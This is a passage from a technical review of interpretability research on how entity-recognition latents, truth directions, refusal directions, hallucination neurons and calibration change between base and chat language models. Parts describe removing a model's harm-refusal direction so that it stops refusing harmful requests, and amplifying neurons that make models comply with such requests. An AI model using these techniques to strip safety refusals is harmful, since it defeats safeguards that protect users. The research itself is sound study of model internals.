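The next step was to find latents that are active on one group and silent on the other. Ferrando and colleagues read the residual stream at the last token of each name and passed it through SAEs, which in Gemma's case had been trained on the base model and on pretraining text. For latent $j$ in layer $l$, they computed the fraction of entities in each group on which it was active, and subtracted one fraction from the other:

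$$f_{l,j}^{\text{known}} = \frac{1}{N^{\text{known}}}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\!\left[a_{l,j}(x_{l,i}^{\text{known}}) > 0\right], \qquad s_{l,j}^{\text{unknown}} = f_{l,j}^{\text{unknown}} - f_{l,j}^{\text{known}}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose a latent is active on 70 of 100 unknown players and 10 of 100 known ones. Its separation score for players is $0.70 - 0.10 = 0.60$. A score of 1 would mean it is active on every unknown player and no known one. The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed.

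A latent could score well on players because it detects something specific to sport. To find general latents, they took each latent's lowest score across the four entity types $t$ and chose the latent for which this was highest:

$$\text{unknown-entity latent} = \arg\max_{l,j}\; \min_{t}\; s_{l,j}^{\text{unknown},\,t}$$

With the invented scores below, the rule selects latent B, although latent A has the higher average.

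| Latent (invented scores) | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, since these would not be specific to entities.

In Gemma 2 2B, the best separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The most general latents were also in the middle layers. Llama showed a similar pattern. The latent chosen for unknown entities responded to an obscure player, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and an invented film, "20 Angry Men", while the one for known entities responded to Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men".

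When researchers search many thousands of latents, a few will separate two groups by chance, so the selected latents need to be tested on new entities. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, did this with 800 held-out entities and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They measured AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. The known-entity latent reached 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745. Both latents therefore still carry information about recognition after post-training, though the unknown-entity latent ranks about a quarter of pairs wrongly.

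### Unfamiliar names or unlikely words?

The latents might respond to how predictable a token is rather than to whether the model recognizes the entity. A model can easily predict "Men" after "12 Angry", but the last token of an obscure name is hard to predict, so a latent that tracked only predictability could look like an entity detector.

Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text by comparing each latent's activation with the probability the model had given to the token. The correlations were negligible, at most 0.067 in any of the three models, which makes surprise an unlikely explanation by itself. The test isn't decisive, though, because each latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only about 0.5% of tokens. The correlation over all tokens would therefore be small even if the latent were active only on surprising ones. They also found that tokens that activated the unknown-entity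 latents tended to have somewhat lower probabilities than usual.

They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models should not know:

| Share of these songs on which the latent was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in every model. But in both Gemma models, the unknown-entity latent did not activate on almost half of the new songs, so its inactivity is poor evidence that a model knows an entity. Song titles often reuse common phrases, which may explain some of the misses.

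Spelling is a bigger concern in studies that use invented names. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* classified entities as real or fake with 83% accuracy using only the length of a name's input vector, before any layer had processed it. However, it also found an attention head that separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly. Ferrando and colleagues mostly avoided the spelling problem because their unknown entities were real ones from Wikidata.

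### Steering the chat model with base-model latents

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these latents affect refusals in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which its developers had trained to refuse some questions it could not answer. They rephrased the unfinished sentences as questions and gave the model 100 about unknown entities. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of a set of stock phrases, such as a statement that the model lacked access to real-time information.

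They added a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. The steering strength was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector at the layers where they added it.

Without steering, the model refused some of the questions. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types, and adding the known-entity direction reduced them slightly. Editing the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction reduced refusals sharply. Steering with ten random latents at the same layer and strength provided a comparison, which helps to separate the effect of this particular direction from the effect of any steering that strong.

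The responses changed with steering strength. The unsteered model answered Berlin when asked where Leo Barnhorst, an obscure player, was born. At a strength of 200, it said it had no access to such personal details, and at 400 it said it could find no information about him. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player, and from 700 upwards its replies began to contain stray text and a different surname. Steering also worked in the opposite direction in one example. The chat model refused a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but invented an answer after the researchers added the known-entity direction.

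The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's chat model already refused most questions about unknown entities, so the researchers also tested questions about known ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction increased refusals and removing it reduced them, but adding the known-entity direction did not reduce them. In Haiku, artificially activating the recognition features was enough to make the model invent a sport.

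Gemma's dictionary was trained on the base model, so it is unlikely to contain a detector that post-training created from scratch. The transfer experiment is therefore good evidence that chat models inherit a signal that can influence whether they refuse.

### How recognition affects the retrieval of facts

A base model rarely needs to refuse, but pretraining may still produce such a detector because it helps control whether the model looks up facts. Ferrando and colleagues located the attention heads that move a requested fact from the entity's name to the answer. They copied activations from a prompt about a known entity into one about an unknown entity and measured how much this restored the original answer.

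For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, attention head 5 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B (L18H5) extracts words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. For the song "Boombastic", it extracts "Jamaican" and "Reggae". Both this head and head 3 in layer 20 (L20H3) attend much less to the name when the entity is unknown.

To see how a latent could cause this, consider how attention works. A head compares a query vector $q$, computed at the position that needs information, with a key vector $k$ at each earlier position. It pays more attention to a position when $q \cdot k$ is larger. The key is computed from the residual stream $x$ at that position, so adding a direction $d$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the comparison. Leaving out normalisation and scaling,

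$$k = xW_K, \qquad q\cdot k \;\rightarrow\; q\cdot k + \alpha\, q\cdot(dW_K)$$

If the last term is negative, the head pays less attention to the name and retrieves less from it.

Steering changed attention as we would expect from this account. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name reduced attention to the name, even when the model knew the entity, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. To check that this was specific to the recognition latents, Ferrando and colleagues compared their effects on average attention with those of ten random latents. The top known-entity latent increased attention significantly more in 10 of 10 comparisons in both Gemma models and in 7 of 10 in Llama. The top unknown-entity latent reduced it significantly more in 9 of 10 in Gemma 2 2B and 10 of 10 in Llama, but only 1 of 10 in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best unknown-entity latent did so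 in 9 of 10.

These experiments used unfinished sentences, apparently with the base models. They suggest that the detector is useful in pretraining for reasons unrelated to refusal, since an attention head that looks up facts about an unknown entity would mostly retrieve noise.

The latents had a smaller effect on a model's answers about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". "Yes" scored higher even for unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction widened this gap slightly, and adding the unknown-entity direction narrowed the gap for known entities.

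### Does the chat model normally rely on these latents?

Steering at twice the length of the residual stream shows that a direction can cause refusals, but ordinary refusals may have a different cause. Che and Li tested this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the steering experiment with 400 questions and a strength of 400. Refusals rose from 33% to 79%, as classified by a language model. Counting stock phrases instead would have given 92.3%, so some of the original near-100% rate may have come from responses that contained such a phrase but were not real refusals.

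On questions about unknown entities, the latent's encoder score was usually about 5 and reached at most 31.7. Steering raised it to about 118. On another 400 questions, Che and Li changed the latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it to 15.5, a high but natural value, raised the refusal rate from 37.0% to 38.5%, which could be due to chance. Setting it to 117.8 raised the rate to 49.0%. This effect was smaller than in the steering experiment, probably because that experiment also changed later tokens.

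This objection applies less to the attention results. The statistical tests on Gemma used a strength of 100, which by Che and Li's conversion would bring a typical score for an unknown entity to about 33, just above the natural maximum.

Che and Li also exchanged natural values between questions. They matched 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones, and the model refused 27.7 percentage points more often in the unknown group. They then copied the latent's value from each unknown-entity question ($c_1$) into its known-entity partner ($c_0$). If $Y(c, Z)$ is the refusal rate on question $c$ when the latent has value $Z$, the share of the natural difference that this reproduces is

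$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\,\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\,\right]}$$

Copying the values the other way shows what share of the difference disappears. For comparison, the same experiment was run in both Gemma and Llama with a broader familiarity direction, which is the difference between the average activations for unknown and known entities.

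| What the researchers exchanged | Chat model | Difference reproduced | Difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Broader familiarity direction | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Broader familiarity direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four effects of the individual latents was clearly different from zero. The unknown-entity latent's 12% corresponds to about 3.4 percentage points of refusal. The broader directions had larger effects, so recognition seems to contribute to ordinary refusals, though differently in the two models. In Llama, copying the direction's value was nearly enough to produce the usual refusals, but removing the direction made little difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information.

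These results appear to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, in which refusals fell sharply after they removed the unknown-entity direction from the weights. But that edit affected every layer and token, while Che and Li changed a single position. When Che and Li removed a separate direction for refusing instructions, editing one position reduced refusals by 6 percentage points, while editing everywhere reduced them by 45. Their single-position experiment on the latent may therefore underestimate its role. Editing the weights may overestimate it, because this also removes whatever other features write along the same direction.

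In a further test of fact retrieval, Gemma was 11.2 percentage points more accurate when questions used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", rather than a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the entire residual stream from the common-name prompt to the rare-alias prompt recovered almost all of this advantage, but copying only the known-entity latent's value recovered none. So although strong steering with this latent changes attention, its natural value does not account for the advantage of common names.

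Other base-model latents detect unfamiliar names without affecting refusals. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* describes one in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of fake entities and no real ones. Amplifying it by a factor of up to fifty did not change how often the chat model refused. The latent may come too late to affect refusals, since the heads in layers 18 and 20 have already retrieved the facts by then.

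The argument for inheritance therefore has a gap. The two latents come from the base model, but at natural values they explain little of the chat model's behaviour. The broader familiarity direction explains more, at least in Gemma, but Che and Li took it from the chat model, so we don't know whether the base model had it. Researchers could close the gap by computing this direction in the base model and swapping its natural values in the chat model.

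### Did post-training repurpose the detector?

The detector was repurposed only if it had a different function in the base model and little or no effect on refusals there. The attention experiments are reasonable evidence for a different function, but the detector's effect on refusals in the base model remains untested. Ferrando and colleagues report refusal rates only for chat models, Che and Li ran their entity experiments only on chat models, and there seems to be no published test on a base model.

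The closest evidence comes from *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, which compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B along an axis from confident opening words, such as "The", to cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". In the base model, real entities lay 23.2 units further towards the cautious end than fake ones. In the chat model, fake entities lay 49.8 units further towards that end than real ones. We would expect this reversal if post-training had connected unfamiliarity to cautious replies.

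However, the study did not steer the base model or give it prompts that made refusal a likely continuation. The axis also comes from the model's output vocabulary, so it mostly measures which opening words the model is likely to produce. The change in order could reflect either a new connection from the old detector or a general change in how the model begins its answers.

Brzezinka found that probes could separate real from fabricated Polish names in all four model families tested, including the three in which no chat model refused without special prompting. The names were matched for token count, so length is unlikely to explain the result. A base model could therefore plausibly recognise names without that recognition being connected to refusal, as repurposing requires.

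A direct test would be to give the base model a transcript of questions and answers in which the answerer sometimes says "I don't know". Researchers would then add the unknown-entity direction, first at natural values and then at larger ones, and count how often the model continues with that reply. If refusals rose at natural values, the direction would already have been connected to refusal before post-training, and reweighting would be the better description. If attention to names changed but refusals did not, that would support repurposing. The transcript itself could teach the model to link unfamiliar names with "I don't know", so some versions should include that reply only after questions that are unanswerable for other reasons.

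Post-training may also leave the detector's own connections almost unchanged and only make refusal the default response, as it seems to be in Haiku. The detector would still reduce attention to unfamiliar names, so the model would retrieve fewer facts about them. With little support for any particular answer, the model would refuse by default. Steering the chat model with the unknown-entity latent would then increase refusals even if post-training had never connected the latent to anything new.

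Researchers could test this explanation by steering the chat model while holding its attention patterns fixed. If refusals no longer rose, the effect would depend on the retrieval of facts. If they still rose, the detector would have to influence refusal by another route, and repeating the experiment on the base model could show whether that route existed before post-training.

### When does recognition form in pretraining?

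Finding a latent in a finished base model doesn't show when it formed. Researchers have followed other features through pretraining, but no one seems to have published the same analysis for the latents that separate known from unknown entities.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In Pythia, a family of open models, features that detect specific tokens gave way to more abstract ones as training went on. One feature listed in the paper detects names and titles several words long. Such a feature can show that a phrase is a name, but a model also has to learn which names it has facts about.

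*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) traces concepts from academic subjects through the training of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and the share rose most, by 55.9 percentage points, between steps 30,000 and 40,000. The study used an SAE trained on the final checkpoint. If a feature changes direction during training, the SAE may miss its earlier form, and the feature will then seem to appear later than it did.

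Some evidence suggests that familiarity depends on the text a model was trained on. Brzezinka compared a familiarity score with the number of views of each entity's Polish Wikipedia page. The rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B and 0.28 in a model built on it with further pretraining on Polish text. It was 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 in its Polish counterpart. Brzezinka attributes the increases to the Polish text, but the Polish models had also been instruction-tuned, which could have contributed. However, correlations were at most 0.11 in the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 chat models, which suggests that instruction tuning alone does not produce the increase.

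*LMEnt* (2025) provides the materials for a better test. Its training text contains 3.6 billion tokens, with annotations for about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. It comes with models of up to 1 billion parameters, with checkpoints saved every 1,000 training steps. Researchers could use these to find out how many times an entity has to appear in training before a known-entity latent responds to it, and whether that happens before or after the model can recall a fact about the entity.

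### A separate signal for wrong answers

Since a model can recognise an entity without knowing the requested fact, Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that distinguish correct answers from errors. They used chat models for this, excluded refusals and read the activations just before the answer began. They chose the latents whose average activation differed most reliably between right and wrong answers across entity types.

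The best-known result comes from Gemma 2B IT, an 18-layer, first-generation Gemma chat model, not the Gemma 2 models used in the steering experiments. A single latent in layer 13 separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The test covered only films, cities and songs because the model refused almost every question about players. Latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B showed similar differences.

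In ordinary web text, the Gemma 2B latent activates where information is missing, such as when the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" or the police have not disclosed a man's condition. Such passages are common in news articles, so a base model could have learned the feature from them. But the dictionary was trained on the chat model, and Ferrando and colleagues did not look for the latent in the base model.

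## Do signals of truth, error and confidence survive post-training?

Ferrando and colleagues took their latents from base models but counted refusals only in chat models. Other researchers have measured the same internal signals in a base model and the chat model made from it. They find that the signal separating true statements from false ones hardly changes, and that neurons that predict a chat model's errors also predict the base model's. The direction for harm refusal transfers less well. The probabilities that models assign to their answers change a great deal, usually towards overconfidence.

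Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, covering factual knowledge, truthfulness, harm refusal and confidence. They mainly studied the base, SFT-only and finished chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

### Where the models store facts

To find where a model retrieves a fact, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Four labelled examples came first, so that even the base model would reply TRUE or FALSE. The researchers copied the residual stream at one layer and one token from the true statement's run into the false statement's run, and measured how far the reply moved towards TRUE:

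$$M_i^{\ell} = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})} \quad \text{after copying layer } \ell,\ \text{token } i$$

Repeating this copying for every layer and token gives a map of where the information matters. Copying had a large effect only at the subject, the object and the last token. In both model families, the maps of the base model and the finished chat model correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, including one with facts drawn from SFT data.

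These correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are, because Du and colleagues first set every value in the lower half of a map's range to zero, which discards any disagreement about weaker locations. Even so, single points differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the main locations clearly coincide, so post-training probably doesn't cause refusals by moving where a chat model stores facts.

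Activations copied from the base model into the chat model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones. The failures could also mean that post-training rotated or rescaled the old representations enough for the base model's later layers to process them incorrectly.

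### Telling true statements from false ones

Du and colleagues defined a truthfulness direction $t$ as the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements. This direction can also serve as a probe, $p = \sigma(h^{\top}t)$, where $h$ is the activation at the last token of a new statement. The directions from the base, SFT and chat models were nearly parallel.

They also used $t$ for steering. If $P$ is the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE for a set of false statements, and $\tilde P$ is the same quantity after adding $t$, the effect is

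$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P}$$

An effect of 1 means that the model has become certain that the false statements are true. They made the opposite change for true statements. The results for Llama's chat model show how little is lost by taking the direction from the base model, with each row tested on a dataset that played no part in finding the direction:

| Statements about | Accuracy, chat model's own probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base model's direction |
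|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe did better than the chat model's own probe on three of the six datasets. In Mistral, the steering effects of the two directions differed by at most 0.02.

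A probe might detect differences in wording rather than truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this objection on earlier probes by Marks and Tegmark, whose data Du and colleagues partly reused. A classifier trained only on the wording of statements about cities scored 0.50 (chance) on negated statements about Spanish words, while probes on the activations of two Llama 2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives evidence that the truth direction comes from pretraining. Its probes separated true from false statements perfectly in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, but did little better than chance after the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones.

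Probes transfer between models better for some kinds of correctness than for others. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) transferred probes using a fitted map between the models' activations. When the map was fitted on data that included prompts from the task, probes for truthful answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, transferred in every direction, including between a base model and its chat version. When the map was fitted on general text, probes for correct answers to ARC, a science question set, transferred poorly into base models.

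A probe that works in two models shows that they share a signal, but either model might not use it. The steering results are stronger evidence, because adding the same direction changed the replies of both. For statements about cities, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.83 in the base model and 0.90 in the chat model. We would expect this if post-training had barely changed the mechanism for labelling statements. However, Du and colleagues added the direction at five successive layers in Llama, so the total push may have been larger than the natural difference between true and false statements.

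Labelling a statement is also a different task from answering a question. When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the prompt contains no claim to label. These experiments don't show that a chat model uses its truth direction when it answers a question, or that the direction affects whether it replies "I don't know".

### Why the refusal direction transfers less well

Du and colleagues got a different result for harm refusal. They used the same method to find a direction in each model, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed the direction while the model processed 100 other harmful requests, or added it while the model processed 100 harmless ones, and counted the replies that opened with a stock refusal.

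| Model after post-training | Intervention | Refusals without it | With the model's own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Remove, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Add, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | Remove, harmful requests | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | Add, harmless requests | 1% | 100% | 85% |
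| Gemma 2 9B, chat | Remove, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | Add, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | Remove, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | Add, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |

They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction is of limited use afterwards. This fits the finished Llama and Gemma models, but it fits Qwen less well, since removing the base model's direction stopped most of Qwen's refusals. In the SFT version of Llama, adding the base model's direction produced refusals to 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% in the base model.

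Du and colleagues regard the SFT result as abnormal. They suggest that SFT leaves a model easily pushed into refusing, and that the DPO stage used to train the finished chat model reduced this tendency. Their data can't confirm this because the two Llama models come from separate training runs. The Tülu 3 project produced the SFT version, and Meta produced the finished model.

The base model's direction may also not be a refusal direction. Llama's base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its two averages probably reflects harmful content more than refusal. Removing the direction from that model lowered refusals only to 17%. If the direction mainly reflects harmful content, the experiment shows only that this signal from the base model does not by itself control refusals in the chat model, not that post-training replaced an old refusal direction.

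In Llama, the base and chat directions also had very low cosine similarity. But Du and colleagues used the most effective token position for each model, which was four tokens from the end of the prompt in the base model and the last token in the chat model. The prompt formats differed too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that, even within one model, adding an instruction to judge correctness can make truth directions for simple factual tasks almost perpendicular to those found without it in early and middle layers. Token position can't be the whole explanation, though, because Du and colleagues used the last token for both Gemma models, and transfer was still poor.

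A base model's probe can also still read a signal after the signal's direction has rotated. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests lie four standard deviations apart along the chat model's own direction, and that the base model's probe points 60° away from it. If the scatter is the same in all directions, the separation along the probe is $4\cos 60^\circ = 2$ standard deviations. For two normal distributions separated by $d$ standard deviations, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. The AUROC is therefore 0.998 along the chat model's direction and still 0.92 along the probe.

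*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found this kind of robustness in a probe for unsafe requests, which had an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.931 in four base models. When the probe was applied unchanged to the instruction-tuned versions, its AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027, although the direction had rotated. So a base model's direction can detect a property well in the tuned model even if it steers that model poorly. A probe works if the two groups it separates differ along its direction, whereas steering works only if later layers respond to that direction. Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues for the reverse case, in which a chat model's refusal direction works in its base model.

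### Neurons that predict hallucinations

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of error in individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. They studied six chat models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without refusing. This removes questions the model got right or wrong by luck.

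For each neuron $j$, they then computed its share of the MLP's output at the words that contained the answer:

$$c_j = \frac{\lVert w_j z_j \rVert_2}{\lVert h \rVert_2}$$

Here $z_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_j$ its output weights and $h$ the output of the whole MLP. A linear classifier learned to separate answer words in false responses from answer words in correct ones and from all other words. A penalty on the size of the classifier's weights pushed most of them to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight, which Gao and colleagues call H-neurons, made up at most 0.035% of a model's neurons.

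On new trivia questions, classifiers using these neurons identified hallucinations with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions and, in five models, on questions about invented things. In Llama 3.1 8B, their accuracy on questions about invented things was 43%, below the 51% for random neurons.

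Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 to test what the neurons do. Higher factors generally made the chat models accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when a user objected and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as promoting "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. If this is right, the neurons link hallucination to failing to refuse harmful requests. However, the effects did not always change smoothly as the factor increased, and they acknowledge that strong amplification may push a model outside its normal range.

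They give two kinds of evidence that the neurons arise in pretraining. First, they applied the chat models' classifiers to the base models without retraining the classifiers. The AUROC was above chance in all six models on all three question sets, and exceeded 0.86 for the Mistral models on trivia. This is good evidence that the neurons' activity already differs between right and wrong answers after pretraining. However, above-chance performance is a low bar, because random neurons also achieved it in the chat models.

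The second kind of evidence comes from the weights. Gao and colleagues ranked neurons by how little their input and output weights had changed in post-training, with 1 for the most stable. H-neurons had an average rank of about 0.97 in Mistral Small. For the Gemma and Llama models, they report only that the average exceeded 0.58, where 0.5 would be typical. The comparison also left out the gate weights, which help determine when a neuron is active. Stable weights make it unlikely that post-training created the H-neurons, but the signals that reach them could still have changed.

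Gao and colleagues scaled the neurons only in chat models, so the causal part of the claim doesn't extend to base models. A base model may have the same neurons active on wrong answers without those neurons causing it to comply. The experiment therefore favours the view that chat models inherit an error signal, but leaves it equally possible that post-training reweights or repurposes that signal.

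*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the selection in two chat models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma. The neurons again predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia in Gemma. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had left out, and resampling the training data changed which ones it chose. The method seems to pick a few neurons from a larger group that shares a signal, so the specific neurons matter less than that signal.

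Silencing the neurons that supposedly cause errors had a small effect. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when Cavus and colleagues silenced random neurons in the same layers. Accuracy could have fallen even if these neurons do cause errors, because Cavus and colleagues counted every refusal as incorrect and the model may have refused more often instead of guessing. Separating refusals from wrong answers would show whether this happened.

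The signal is also less general than the first tests suggested. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) compared six domains, including law, finance and computer code, in five models. Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in a different one. There may therefore be several error signals, and evidence that one survives post-training doesn't establish that the others do.

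### How post-training changes confidence

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) trace research on how post-training affects calibration to work from 2022 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 report. The early finding was that base models are generally well calibrated and that post-training makes their calibration worse.

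*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to its most likely answer on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. It could predict text better by lowering that probability whenever it is 70%. Pretraining rewards better prediction, so it should remove any miscalibration that the model can easily learn to correct. The model can only make this correction if it can estimate how likely it is to give a particular answer before it starts writing. The argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which optimises a reward instead of the likelihood of text.

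They tested the idea on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters by sampling many responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but chat models were not. Base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably well calibrated either, so good calibration should not be treated as a fixed property of base models.

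Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of the chat format. They compared six base models with their chat versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and ran the chat versions with and without the format. They sorted the probabilities into ten bins and computed the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

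which is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Three of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Base model | Chat model without chat format | Chat model with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |

Across all six, training added 13.1 percentage points to the error and the format added another 2.7, so most of the change is in the weights. The format also matters because models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it came from the user. In the test with the smallest difference, the gap averaged 15.8 points.

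Supervised fine-tuning may be enough to cause overconfidence. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares Pythia with Dolly, a model made by fine-tuning Pythia on instructions. At 7 billion parameters, the calibration error on questions about causal language was 0.13 for Pythia and 0.36 for Dolly. But Pythia answered almost at random with suitably low confidence, so its good calibration doesn't mean its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

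Reinforcement learning can worsen overconfidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training with automatically checked answers raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses. Rewarding varied outputs during training reduced the overconfidence, and penalising variety increased it.

For hallucination, the most important errors are those a model makes with high confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 95%. On 22,267 factual questions, five base models made 38 to 104 such errors each, while their chat versions made 560 to 2,061. These counts are rough because the paper's tables disagree, giving either 1,366 or 1,630 for Mistral 7B's chat model. Predictable filler words in longer replies might also raise the average probability.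 Without chat formatting, the chat models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

Huang and colleagues also found that repeated sampling became less useful for catching errors. Disagreement between samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in chat models. Gao and colleagues' classifiers still worked in chat models, which suggests that a model's activations can carry information about an error that its output probabilities no longer reflect. The two studies used different questions and models, so a direct comparison is still needed.

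Huang and colleagues applied the final output step to the residual stream at every layer of Mistral 7B to see where the confidence arises. On confident answers, the top token was barely ahead of the second for the first 85% of the layers, and then its lead grew sharply within about three layers. Confident answers in the base model showed the same pattern, as we would expect if post-training made an existing late step happen more often. But selecting only answers that ended with high confidence guarantees some of this similarity. The method can also miss information that middle layers hold in a form the output step can't decode.

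DPO is one plausible cause of the larger leads. If $\Delta$ measures how much more the model has come to favour the preferred response over the rejected one, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) < 0$$

The DPO loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the preferred and rejected responses apart, though more and more weakly. When Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral chat model with DPO, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight. This was a stress test, so the effect in ordinary post-training is probably smaller.

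### Do entropy neurons explain the change?

Post-training might make models overconfident by weakening entropy neurons, which can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. These neurons have large output weights but little direct effect on any token's score. They lengthen the residual stream vector, which causes the final normalisation step to shrink all the scores together. If two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 88%. Halving both scores lowers that probability to 73% but keeps the first token ahead.

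Du and colleagues looked for this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each neuron in the last layer, with output weights $w$, they measured how unevenly it affects the scores of different tokens:

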